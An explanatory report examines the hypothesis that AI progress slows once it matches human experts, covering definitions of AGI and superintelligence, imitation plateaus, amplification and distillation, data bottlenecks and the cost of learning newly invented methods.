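# A catch-up slowdown and the gap between AGI and superintelligence

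## AGI, superintelligence and the gap between them

The catch-up slowdown is the hypothesis that artificial intelligence (AI) gains ability quickly until it matches human experts, and more slowly after that. Up to the experts' level, AI can learn from what people have already written, solved and built. Above that level there is no better human work to learn from, so further gains have to come from trial and discovery. If the hypothesis is right, the gap in time between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence (ASI) could be years. AGI means AI that performs about as well as a skilled human across nearly all cognitive tasks, and ASI means AI well beyond the best humans, or beyond large human organisations, across nearly all of them. Those who expect a short gap mostly argue that AI will take over AI research, or that a company with one human-level AI can run a great many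 copies of it.

For a long time, the period after AGI was a subject for philosophers. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay from Google DeepMind, describes it as now moving from speculation to empirical research and questions of governance.

### How current models learn

The hypothesis starts from how developers train large language models. In pretraining, a model processes an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and at each point assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average of −log p(next token | preceding text), which means giving a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A model that did this perfectly would match the distribution of human writing, including its mistakes. This helps explain why pretraining lifts a model towards human level in so many fields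 at once, and why some researchers expect pure imitation to stall near that level.

Developers then fine-tune the model on expert demonstrations. They pay programmers, doctors or lawyers to write good answers, and train the model on this smaller, better collection by much the same rule. The quality of the answers depends on the people who write them.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores each result, and training makes the steps behind the high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to supply a solution, so the method itself doesn't limit the model to human level, but it does need a score. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that when results are easy to check, developers can train against the check and the finished model can use it to catch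 its own mistakes while it works. Tests provide such a check for a program, but a choice of research direction has no easy check, or none for months.

Arguments about how far this training can go often use *effective compute*, which combines hardware, money and ideas into one number. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, uses it to compare an older model with a newer one. It estimates how many times the older model's computation a team would have needed to match the newer model using the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt. If the newer model uses twice the computation, and its algorithms need only a third as much for the same result, effective compute has grown sixfold. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computation per dollar, 2.5 for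 spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. They also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithms, which would double the total.

Effective compute measures input, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether steady tenfold growth in it would produce even increments of ability, exponential growth in ability, or something in between. In these terms, the catch-up slowdown is the claim that each further tenfold increase adds less ability once the experts' work has run out.

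*Sample efficiency* is how little data a learner needs to acquire a skill. Current models are inefficient, needing far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This mattered less while human text was plentiful. Above expert level, new data may have to come from experiments that take time and money, which puts an inefficient learner at a much greater disadvantage. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), is generally skeptical of claims about the limits of current methods, but two seem especially plausible to him, data efficiency and continual learning (the ability to go on learning while at work). Genewein and colleagues are less worried about data. They think developers may get past a shortage of good human text fairly smoothly by training on what models generate as they act in simulations and in the real world.

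### Where the gap begins and ends

Genewein and colleagues set a fairly low bar for AGI and a very high one for artificial superintelligence (ASI). Their AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, whereas the usual definition requires it to match a skilled human. Their ASI outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI reliably beats them, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They fix the date because people with better tools can do more, so the human standard would otherwise keep moving, and people with good enough tools could meet any standard by building an ASI and giving it the problem.

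Both definitions are based on a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every computable task and gives simpler tasks more weight. Nobody can calculate it for a real system. Genewein and colleagues use it to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, so the exact position of either threshold matters less than a large distance between them. Leaving the thresholds inexact is reasonable in a survey of technical routes to ASI, but it makes the time from AGI to ASI harder to estimate.

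The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the transition from AGI to superintelligence a takeoff, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he sorted takeoffs by length. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom measures from the point when a machine matches a representative adult who has ordinary modern tools to the point when it far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity, a higher threshold than even DeepMind's. These categories are coarse for this report's purposes, since a gap of six months and a gap of eight years both count as moderate.

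People also disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had arrived. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and one of the first people to use the term AGI, disagreed, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays the Financial Times. Legg kept to an older forecast of a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, and doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's own standard. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, quotes that standard as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra was writing in January 2026, when people were having much the same argument about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

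### Milestones that forecasters use

Partly because of such quarrels, many forecasters have stopped using the word AGI and forecast narrower events instead, most of them about AI research. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, also in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines human-AI parity in a field as the point when removing all the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people. Redwood Research words the test as a choice between firing every human in the field and going back to the AI of 2020. At parity, people may still be better at many important parts of the work, and firing them may still do real damage. Cotra uses the word supremacy for a later stage, when removing the people would speed up progress. Chess is already at that stage if the goal is to win as many games as possible per dollar.

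The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is a higher bar than parity. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, places it roughly where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In the project's model, which is more exact, the SAR must match the "research taste" (skill at choosing directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments) of a staff in which every researcher is as good as the best one. It must do this with 1% of the company's computing power, and must also be able to take over all the coding with 5%.

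A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) could still be a poor lawyer. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in almost every kind of cognitive work. In the AI Futures Project's model, the working test for TED-AI is whether the system could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. Redwood Research worries, with some reason, that this test is weaker than the definition, since most remote jobs do not need a top expert. In its own forecasts, Redwood also requires the AI to beat human experts in every reasonably important field of research that people can do remotely.

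The AI Futures Project defines an ASI as an AI that exceeds the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This requires much less than matching DeepMind's tens of thousands of experts working for a decade, or at least something different, since DeepMind compares the AI with organisations rather than individuals.

### Uneven abilities

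These definitions all refer to "most" or "virtually all" tasks, but AI does not advance on all tasks at the same rate. In early 2026, a Redwood Research author set AI agents to work, almost unaided, on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 person-years, and judged that they completed 3 to 12 months' worth of useful work. On a hard AI research problem, which involved improving something already well optimised, the same kind of system made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. It was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. These are one researcher's estimates from a handful of projects, and stronger models have come out since, so the levels are out of date, but the contrast between work that tests can check and work that needs judgment is still useful.

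An AI that has only just qualified as AGI will have uneven abilities. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are and lack only generality.

Uneven progress across fields also widens the gap, even without a slowdown. Suppose there are ten fields of work. AI reaches the median person's level in a new field every six months, and in each field it takes one more year to become superhuman. It counts as AGI when it reaches the median in most fields, which happens with the sixth. By then it is already superhuman in four fields and still below the median person in four others. It counts as superintelligent when it is superhuman in all ten, which takes another three years.

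### One curve, several gaps

This example ignores the unevenness and measures the ability of the best AI with a single score, using invented numbers. The median adult scores 0, a median professional 10 and the best human expert 20. An AI that is superintelligent by the AI Futures Project's rule then scores 40, and we can place DeepMind's ASI at 60. AI reaches 0 at the start of 2030 and gains 10 points a year while it still has human work to absorb. That work runs out at a score of 20, and AI then gains 4 points a year.

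| The gap starts when AI matches | The gap ends when AI | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| the median adult (0) | outdoes large organisations of experts (60) | 2030 to 2042 | 12 years |
| a median professional (10) | is superintelligent by the AI Futures Project's rule (40) | 2031 to 2037 | 6 years |
| the median adult (0) | matches the best expert (20) | 2030 to 2032 | 2 years |
| the best expert (20) | is noticeably better than the best expert (22) | early to mid-2032 | 6 months |

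The curve is the same in every row. Measuring from the median adult to the best expert gives two years of steady progress and misses the slowdown, which begins where the measurement stops. The six-month figure sounds like a rapid takeoff, even though it comes entirely from the slow stretch.

Usage in practice varies about as much as the table does. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI. Genewein and colleagues place a system at expert level across the board somewhere between AGI and ASI. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), counts TED-AI, and even a SAR, as a form of superintelligence. The same system can therefore mark the start of the gap, fall within it or mark its end, depending on whose terms are used.

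Survey forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. But Sarma and colleagues do not think better definitions would end the argument, because people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still come to very different conclusions.

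Subtracting one forecast date from another also introduces an error. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and the later date reflects the chance of delay at both. Redwood Research's median dates for AI research parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but its median estimate of the time between them is about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035.

### Stopping, slowing, and slowing for a while

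People who expect AI progress to run into difficulty around human level may have any of three claims in mind, and arguments for one often don't support the others.

The boldest claim is that progress stops at human level. On the invented scale, AI reaches 20 and stays there, so the gap never closes. Genewein and colleagues find this unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems. Even if an AI had no better ideas than a person, its operators could run it faster, give it more working memory and copy it along with everything it had learned. All of these advantages grow with more computation. DeepMind's AlphaGo was already superhuman at Go in 2016, so AI can pass human level in a field where a machine can score the result.

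A more modest claim is that progress slows permanently at human level. The curve in the table shows this case, rising 4 points a year from 2032 onwards and taking five years to go from the best expert's level to a score of 40. This would happen if each step beyond the experts took more research than the last, and AI's own contribution to that research never grew faster than the amount needed. Some runs of the AI Futures Project's model end roughly this way, with self-improvement fizzling out and superintelligence delayed until more computing power is available.

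Progress could also slow once and then speed up again. AI would improve more slowly while it shifted from absorbing human knowledge to producing its own, then faster as automated research produced AI that was better at research, in a software intelligence explosion. If the pace fell to 4 points in 2032 and then doubled each year, AI would reach 24 by the end of 2032 and 32 a year later. It would pass 40 in the middle of 2034, two and a half years after it matched the best expert and six months later than with no slowdown.

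During 2032 the lasting slowdown and the passing one follow the same line, from 20 to 24, so no one could tell from a disappointing year just above expert level which was under way. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about the forces that speed research up and those that make it harder. They say the difference between the two growth rates matters enormously in the long run but is hard to measure early on. The basic catch-up argument gives a reason to expect the pace to drop, which is that AI will run out of better human work to learn from. How long the pace stays down depends on what AI can learn from instead, and how fast.

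## Imitating people could reach human level and then stall

In a stronger version of the catch-up argument, an AI that learns by copying people might lack something people use to work out new things. Nobody would notice as long as there was human work to copy. The AI would come close to human level and then stall until researchers found what was missing.

One candidate is reinforcement learning. *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (an LLM is a large language model) describes how its author, while studying how brains learn, came to think that AI would need reinforcement learning to become dangerously capable. On this view, reinforcement learning must be central to how the system learns, as it is in the brain, so the reinforcement learning from human feedback that developers use to polish a chatbot does not count. The author considers the question still open.

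### Kosoy's imitation plateau

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, made a more precise version of the argument in the era of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. She called the stall an "imitation plateau".

She starts from the idea that imitating a person may be a different and easier kind of task than acting well in the world. The two tasks differ in what learning theorists call realizability. A learning algorithm chooses among a set of hypotheses, and a problem is realizable if one of them is exactly right. A human brain is a small, finite object, so with enough computing power a learner's hypotheses could include an exact description of one, but not of the whole world, which contains the learner itself and every other computer.

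Many mathematical guarantees about learning assume that one of the learner's hypotheses is true. Suppose a learner predicts by taking a weighted average of all its hypotheses and gives the true one a starting weight of w. Its loss on each prediction is −log p, as in pretraining, where p is the probability it gave to what happened. Its total loss then exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most log₂(1/w) bits, however many predictions it makes. If w is one in a million, that is about 20 bits. If none of the hypotheses is true, the same mathematics guarantees only that the learner will do almost as well as its best hypothesis, which may be poor.

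People cope with the world even though they cannot represent it exactly. An algorithm that works only on realizable problems could therefore learn to imitate a person, and so acquire a way of reasoning that works on problems it could not have handled directly. Kosoy does not expect anyone to emulate a brain in full, which would take a great deal of computation, but she thinks a rougher imitation might be good enough in practice.

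AI could then come close to human level before anyone knew how to build general intelligence directly, and it would be hard to improve further. Extra computing power would mostly make the AI a more faithful copy of a person. Kosoy does allow for some superhuman performance, because operators could run the copy faster than a person thinks, remove some of the random noise in human behaviour, and set the starting conditions so that it always performed like the person on a good day. She imagines a period in which AGI exists and automation is proceeding at full pace, but AI itself hardly improves. The plateau ends when researchers, perhaps with AI's help, assemble the missing ingredients, and a fast takeoff may follow. The slowdown would therefore be temporary, although her argument does not determine how long it would last.

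### Copying what people know and copying how they learn

Kosoy's argument best fits a pure imitator, and current language models differ from one in a couple of ways. One is that predicting text can be harder than writing it. Someone keeping a weather diary only has to look at the thermometer, but a model predicting the diary has to know something about the weather. Human level is therefore not a mathematical limit on what a model can learn from text, but it is closer to a limit on what the model will produce. A model that has learned only to predict will write the essay a person would have written, even if it knows enough to write a better one.

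Developers have also stopped relying on imitation alone. According to Genewein and colleagues, the later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or even more. This weakens the argument that AI will stall for lack of reinforcement learning, but it weakens Kosoy's version less. Reinforcement learning has done best on board games, formal proofs and programs with tests, where a computer can represent the rules exactly. Those problems are realizable, or nearly so, which makes success at them weak evidence that the same methods will cope with a world too complicated to represent.

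Another worry is that imitation captures what a person knows at one moment but misses how the person learns over months. Skeptics illustrate this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Suppose AlphaZero stops training at a chess rating of 2500, which is grandmaster level, and a language model studies the complete record of its rise from 0. The model could easily copy the 2500-rated player, but the skeptics think it has no hope of continuing the improvement to 3500, far above any human player, while its internal numbers are frozen. AlphaZero improved by playing millions of games and adjusting its network as it went. The skeptics think a scientist who spends a year mastering a new subject learns in a similar way, and that a frozen imitator of that scientist could not.

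The other side replies that a language model could do much of what AlphaZero does by writing out its analysis. A Go position, with an estimate of the value of each point on the board, takes up only several hundred tokens. A model with a 200,000-token context window could write out about 200 positions, look ahead from one to the next and correct its first estimates. But the corrections last only if the model is trained on them. Both sides therefore accept that the model must keep changing as it learns, but they disagree about how hard that is to arrange. Optimists expect that periodically retraining a model on its own conclusions will be enough, while skeptics think it will take a learning method that aims at something other than imitation.

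Genewein and colleagues mention a related problem, which is that records of what people did leave out some of the causes of their actions, so a model that learns to act from them can form false beliefs. For example, an expert may write a confident answer after checking it, and the model may copy the confidence without checking. They say newer models have improved on such problems, but they do not rule out that some will need a major change of method.

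### Amplification and distillation

In the discussion of Kosoy's proposal, a critic argued that the plateau would soon end, because AIs close to human level could produce better training data than people had. The critic had in mind amplification and distillation, a method that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and two co-authors had described in 2018.

Amplification means getting better answers from a model by using more computation on each question. The model might think for longer, or split a problem into parts and give them to copies of itself. Distillation means training a new model to give the improved answers without the extra computation. Developers then amplify the new model.

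AlphaZero improves by training on the results of its own search. Its network suggests moves, a search through the possible continuations finds better ones, and training shifts the network towards those better moves. The improved network then makes the next search better. Genewein and colleagues think a similar loop could supply language models with data just beyond their present ability. They also report evidence that models stagnate or deteriorate when developers repeatedly train them on unimproved output. Extra thinking also improves the performance of today's models only up to a point.

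For the loop to work, amplification has to add more than distillation loses. Suppose long thinking adds 5 points on some scale of ability. If the new model loses 2 of them, each round gains 3, but if it loses all 5, ability doesn't improve.

Kosoy doubted that distillation would preserve enough. A thousand copies working together for a week form a more complicated system than one person, which makes them harder for the learner to represent. A learner just powerful enough to imitate one person may be unable to imitate the group. Developers could give it more computing power, but she thought this would work no better than running the original imitator faster.

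The critic replied that the real problem was the data. Most slow, deliberate thinking is never written down, so a model that learns from human writing has to infer how the writer got from one line to the next. Any algorithm can be written out as a sequence of thoughts, and a model could learn it from enough examples. On this view, the main obstacle was the cost of producing enough written-out reasoning for models that learn so inefficiently.

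Kosoy had two answers. First, an imitator cannot separate the features of a train of thought that help reach the goal from those that are just one way of phrasing it, so it has to reproduce both, which may be much harder than reaching the goal. Second, a human style of thinking may speed up only in proportion to the computing power behind it, while a completely different algorithm could produce far better thoughts with the same computing power. Copying human thoughts gives no reason to expect that anyone will find that algorithm.

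Developers have since done much of what the critic proposed. Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning makes the chains that lead to high scores more likely. This also addresses Kosoy's first answer, at least on tasks with a reliable score, because the score separates the steps that help from mere phrasing. Her second answer still stands. A model that has become very good at reasoning in words may still be using a poor algorithm, and its developers would have no better algorithm to compare it with.

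### Spare computing power

The critic also argued that even if distillation does not go beyond human level, technology would advance faster if developers could run large numbers of near-human researchers, or run them at many times human speed. That includes AI research, so someone would find the missing ingredient sooner. A long plateau would require AIs that could not run faster than people and remained less effective than very intelligent people. The critic concluded that the length of the plateau depends on how much spare computing power, or "compute overhang", exists when the imitators arrive, not on whether they lack an ingredient.

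Kosoy agreed that spare computing power was the major factor and that the plateau could be rather short. But she thought the amount of spare power could depend on the missing ingredient. Existing chips might provide far more computation than an AI with all the ingredients would need to become superintelligent, but leave none to spare for an imitator without them. Research with imitators could then take years to reach a point that a complete AGI would reach abruptly.

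She later weakened even this claim. Training a model usually takes much more computation than running it, so a company with enough chips to train the first human-level imitator could probably run it faster than a person from the start. She thought a serious effort to speed up research would then probably come not much later than widespread automation.

The critic used GPT-3 to estimate how much computing power an imitator would need to run, and concluded that there was already enough spare capacity. The plateau could last for years only if imitators turned out to need much more than the estimate, or if amplification was hard.

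Kosoy then suggested that data could be a bottleneck. Imitating an average person might be enough to automate many jobs, but competent AI researchers are much rarer, so collecting enough examples of their work would take longer. The AI may also need more data the longer it must think coherently. What a person writes depends partly on outside events that the AI cannot model, so it needs many examples to average out their influence. A thousand hours of recorded work contains a thousand examples of an hour's work, but only about six of a month's. AI might therefore automate short tasks well before it could automate research.

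A shortage of data looks like a better reason to expect a long plateau than a shortage of compute. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and at that rate a compute shortage would not last. Suppose a company at first had only enough compute to run one artificial researcher at human speed. After three years it could run a thousand, if it spent the whole increase on running them and better algorithms reduced the compute needed to run models as much as the compute needed to train them. Even if effective compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, reaching a thousand would take less than eight years. The supply of examples of months-long research does not grow that fast. Redwood Research found that AI performed well on checkable software but poorly at choosing research ideas. Kosoy's data bottleneck would produce roughly this contrast, but so would the difficulty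 of scoring research ideas, even if that were the only problem.

### The abstraction barrier

Imitators may instead lack the ability to form new concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier, and credit the idea to one of their co-authors. People observed the world, arrived at concepts such as force and causality, tested them slowly and wrote them down. Current models learn these concepts from the writing. They are excellent at recombining them, but may be unable to form new ones. If so, AI's rapid progress on tests is little evidence of how fast it will improve later, because the tests cover what people have already worked out. A model could also look superhuman on these tests through speed and memory alone.

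Some experimental evidence supports the claim that models inherit human concepts. Qiu (2025) found that language models could infer a concept from its description. The models' internal representations of concepts also predicted people's judgments and matched patterns of activity in the human brain. The models learned this by predicting text, with no direct contact with the things described. But people already had these concepts, so the result doesn't show whether a model could form a new one.

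The claim that models cannot form new concepts rests on a philosophical argument that one of its co-authors, Lerchner (2026), makes in *The Abstraction Fallacy*. He argues that physical states count as symbols only if someone has decided how to divide them up, for example that one range of voltages in a chip counts as 0 and another as 1. In his view, only a being with experiences can make such a division. He concludes that no program can be conscious merely by running. A reply, *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, praises some of the paper's concepts but calls its conclusion absurd, on the grounds that there is nothing magical about biological brains.

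AI might still be able to make discoveries even if Lerchner is right about consciousness. He distinguishes simulating a mind, which means reproducing its behaviour, from having one, and he accepts that a program can do the former. A program that simulated a great physicist well enough would write down new laws of physics, whether or not it experienced anything.

Philosophers have raised a similar puzzle about people. Jerry Fodor argued that if concepts are definitions and all learning consists of testing hypotheses, nobody can learn a radically new concept, because stating the hypothesis already requires having the concept. Clatterbuck and Gentry, in *Learning incommensurate concepts*, answer him by describing kinds of learning that change the basic features a learner uses to compare things. Things that used to seem unrelated then look alike, and the learner can form a new concept based on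 the similarity. Neural networks also change their features as they train, so AI may be able to learn new concepts this way too.

### A model that has read nothing after Newton's youth

Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without concepts such as calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

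They are probably right, but the failure would not show much about the model. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers identified only in the nineteenth century. It also extended his earlier theory, which grew out of the study of electricity, magnetism and light. Nobody had those observations before Newton, so even a perfect reasoner would have had no grounds for choosing general relativity over countless other theories. Training on trillions of tokens would not help either, because seventeenth-century science could not fill them without endless repetition.

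Newton's law of gravity would be a better test. By 1680 people had Kepler's laws of planetary motion, Galileo's work on falling bodies and good estimates of the distance to the Moon, and Newton worked from material of this kind. If a model had all of this and plenty of time to think but still could not arrive at an inverse-square law, the limit would more plausibly lie in the model.

No human scientist would pass the original test alone. Someone with the best education of 1650 would not have reached general relativity in one lifetime, or even several. People inherit most of their concepts too. Lupyan (2026) argues in *How important is language for human-like intelligence* that language gives each learner compact versions of abstract ideas, such as exact number, that many people have refined over time. Genewein and colleagues themselves say that Einstein could not have derived general relativity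 if he had had to farm or hunt for his food, even if he had every relevant book.

Humanity as a whole passed the test, and it started without any books. People together must therefore have some way of creating concepts, even if no individual could have passed alone. That process involved instruments, arguments, and students who began where their teachers had stopped. The fair comparison is with a large community of AIs that can make observations, keep records and continue training on what they find. If one frozen model with a library of old books failed the test, that would be weak evidence about how such a community would do. AI's recent proofs of long-open conjectures already count against a strict barrier, though mathematics does not require drawing concepts from raw observation.

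A weaker barrier could still make the gap long. AI might be able to form new concepts only as people have, by guessing and then testing the guesses against nature, so its progress would depend on the pace of experiments. Newton published his law of gravity in 1687, 228 years before Einstein completed general relativity. Faster thinking would have shortened that interval, but by how much depends on how much of it physicists spent short of ideas rather than waiting for better telescopes and measurements.

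## Why training gets harder above the level of the best experts

A more moderate view is that AI could slow down above expert level even if it lacks no essential ability. The methods that bring AI to expert level would still work beyond it, but each further gain would be harder to achieve because good training data becomes harder to get. In a forum discussion about whether AI would stall near the top of the human range, one participant thought it more likely that passing the best people would take more expensive data than catching up with them. They doubted that this would slow AI greatly, since AI would also start adding to the supply of data and computing power at about that time.

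Tom Davidson develops this idea in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. He considers a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. He was not convinced that any of the data shortages he examined would keep such an explosion from accelerating, but he expects two problems to slow it. Experts' work can no longer supply better examples once AI surpasses them, and there is no human writing from which AI can learn the methods it invents itself.

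He is less worried about the quantity of data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. But software progress means getting the same ability from less computation and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

### The human-quality ceiling

Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best training data developers can easily get from human experts or from things experts have built. A skilled undergraduate's worked solution is below the ceiling, and a superintelligence's would be above it. He admits the concept is vague. For instance, developers can slightly improve an expert's demonstration, and it is unclear how much they can improve it before it stops counting as the expert's.

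Below the level of the best experts, developers get better data from sources that already exist. They filter out bad text, make variations on good text, and pay people who know more than the average writer on the internet. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Other companies turn existing software into practice environments for reinforcement learning.

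Developers can train an AI to write a database program by taking a good one that people wrote, hiding its code and asking the AI to rebuild it. The original proves that the task is possible and gives the right output for any input, so the developers can score the AI's version by comparing outputs. None of this helps them teach an AI to write a better database program than any that exists. For that, someone has to decide what "better" means, invent tests for it, and find out whether any program could pass them.

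Expert data is already scarce near the top of human skill. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for several leading AI developers, says human expertise heavily limits the work. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, his company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire. He warns that anyone who tries to go too fast will produce "slop".

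Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion usually extrapolate from how much less computation a new model needs to match an old one. Forecasters tend to credit the savings to better algorithms, but Davidson thinks a large share may come from better data. If he is right, and better data is about to become harder to make, forecasts such as his own earlier ones have been too aggressive.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offers some indirect evidence that data matters this much. Models that anyone can download trail the best private ones by only about four months. Competitors can, in effect, copy a model's data by training on its answers, but they cannot copy its developers' training tricks that way. Patel argues that catching up would be harder if the tricks were responsible for most of the progress. This evidence is only suggestive, because tricks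 also spread when researchers publish or change jobs.

The size of the slowdown depends on how much software progress comes from better data. To estimate it roughly, suppose better data accounts for half of that progress, measured in doublings of efficiency, and that data improves at half its old rate above the level of the best experts. Progress then runs at three quarters of its former pace, and each doubling takes a third longer. If data stopped improving altogether, each doubling would take twice as long. If data instead accounts for four fifths of progress and improves at half its old rate, each doubling takes two thirds longer.

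### Making examples that no expert could make

Training data can exceed the level of the best experts because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Davidson points out that experts already build training environments for tasks they could not do themselves, as long as they can recognise success. When a model succeeds at such a task, the record of what it did is better data than any person could have produced.

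Patel describes reinforcement learning as an inefficient way of generating data, and it works only if the model already has some chance of success. If that chance is one in a thousand per attempt, the model has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand attempts. If it is one in a million, the figure falls to 0.1%. Patel says this is why developers first need so many expert demonstrations, which raise the model's chances enough for reinforcement learning to work. Above the level of the best experts, no expert can provide those demonstrations. Developers can still arrange tasks in order of difficulty, each just within the model's reach, but someone has to design them.

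An imperfect checker also becomes less useful as the tasks get harder. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are right. If it is right once in a thousand attempts, only about 9% are, and the model would be training mostly on errors. A proof checker or a very thorough set of tests can avoid this, but an AI judge reading an essay probably can't.

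Experiments on language models give this reply only moderate support. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, three models wrote solutions and then checked them step by step, while human annotators decided which steps were correct. All three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a checker that approved every step would score the same as the solver. It also covers only work that people can still judge, since the annotators had to understand the solutions.

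*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to solve problems did not by itself make it better at checking its own solutions, although training it to check did make it better at solving. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites theoretical work in which repeated self-improvement closes the gap between the two abilities. The model would then have nothing more to gain from its own judgment and would need an outside check to keep improving.

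An AI can also produce better examples by thinking for longer and then train on the results, as in amplification and distillation. Davidson accepts that this will work, but points out that each example takes a lot of scarce computing power that could otherwise be used to run experiments. Human experts can write demonstrations above the level of today's models without special effort, but once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to generate the examples itself.

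### The paradigm tax

Davidson's second problem begins when AI changes the field it works in. In his account, by the time AI matches people at AI research, the AIs will be far more numerous, faster and better read than the people. They will probably still be worse at learning from small amounts of data, but they will have made up for it by training on millions of posts about today's methods, billions of lines of code and years' worth of practice environments. None of this material covers a method that AI has only just invented. The resulting loss of ability is the paradigm tax.

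Suppose one of a thousand copies of an AI researcher finds a new way for a network to store what it learns. It has the results in its working memory, but the other 999 copies don't, so it writes a paper. After reading the paper, the others can follow its instructions, but they haven't learned which settings make the method fail, how it interacts with other methods, or what an early sign of trouble looks like. A human researcher would pick up much of this in a few weeks of practice.

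The company then adds the paper to the training data for its next model, where it is a few thousand words among trillions. Current models learned about the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of them, from a huge number of tutorials, questions, arguments and programs that used it in different settings, rather than from the 2017 paper that introduced it. So the next model understands the new method only superficially. It may be worse than human researchers on this method even if it matched them on the old ones. Davidson compares this to general relativity, which physicists understand much better today than Einstein did in 1917.

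AI can write the missing tutorials by applying the new method to thousands of problems, recording what happens, and turning the records into explanations and exercises. With enough of this material, a new model could work with the method as well as current models work with the Transformer. Davidson thinks this is feasible but would take a lot of resources, and AI research today doesn't need this step because people have already written the tutorials. Rewording one paper a million times may help a model learn its contents, but the rewordings won't show where the method fails unless someone has run it and found out. Davidson adds that artificial data is often less effective for training than human data, and that training on artificial data alone often works less well than training on a mixture of the two.

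A company can also avoid the tax by sticking with methods its AIs already know. But it then gives up any gains from the new method, so progress still slows.

### Why weak sample efficiency keeps the tax high

If AI learned as efficiently as people do, one good paper and some practice would be enough, and the tax would almost disappear. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while the leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions, roughly a hundred thousand to a million times as many.

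Many people object that the comparison is unfair, because a person starts with a brain shaped by evolution and also learns from sight and touch. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold anything like a trained model, and that people born deaf or blind are just as intelligent as everyone else. His best answer is that an educated person does not need a hundred teachers to learn one more programming language, but a fully pretrained model still needs data from hundreds of experts for each new skill. The paradigm tax depends on the cost of adding one new skill to a model that already has many.

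Larger models learn more from each token, but Patel shows that size alone cannot close the gap. He uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to their training runs:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers), D is the number of training tokens, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other two terms are the error from having too small a model and the error from having too little data. Because these terms add, making the model infinitely large removes only the first. With the published exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, and the best balance of size and data, the first term is about 0.8 times the second. Removing it lets the data term grow by a factor of 1.8 with no change in the total error. Developers could then reach the same error with about 8.5 times less data, a figure Patel gives as roughly ten.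 That is very little compared with a factor of a hundred thousand, so a real solution would need a different way of learning.

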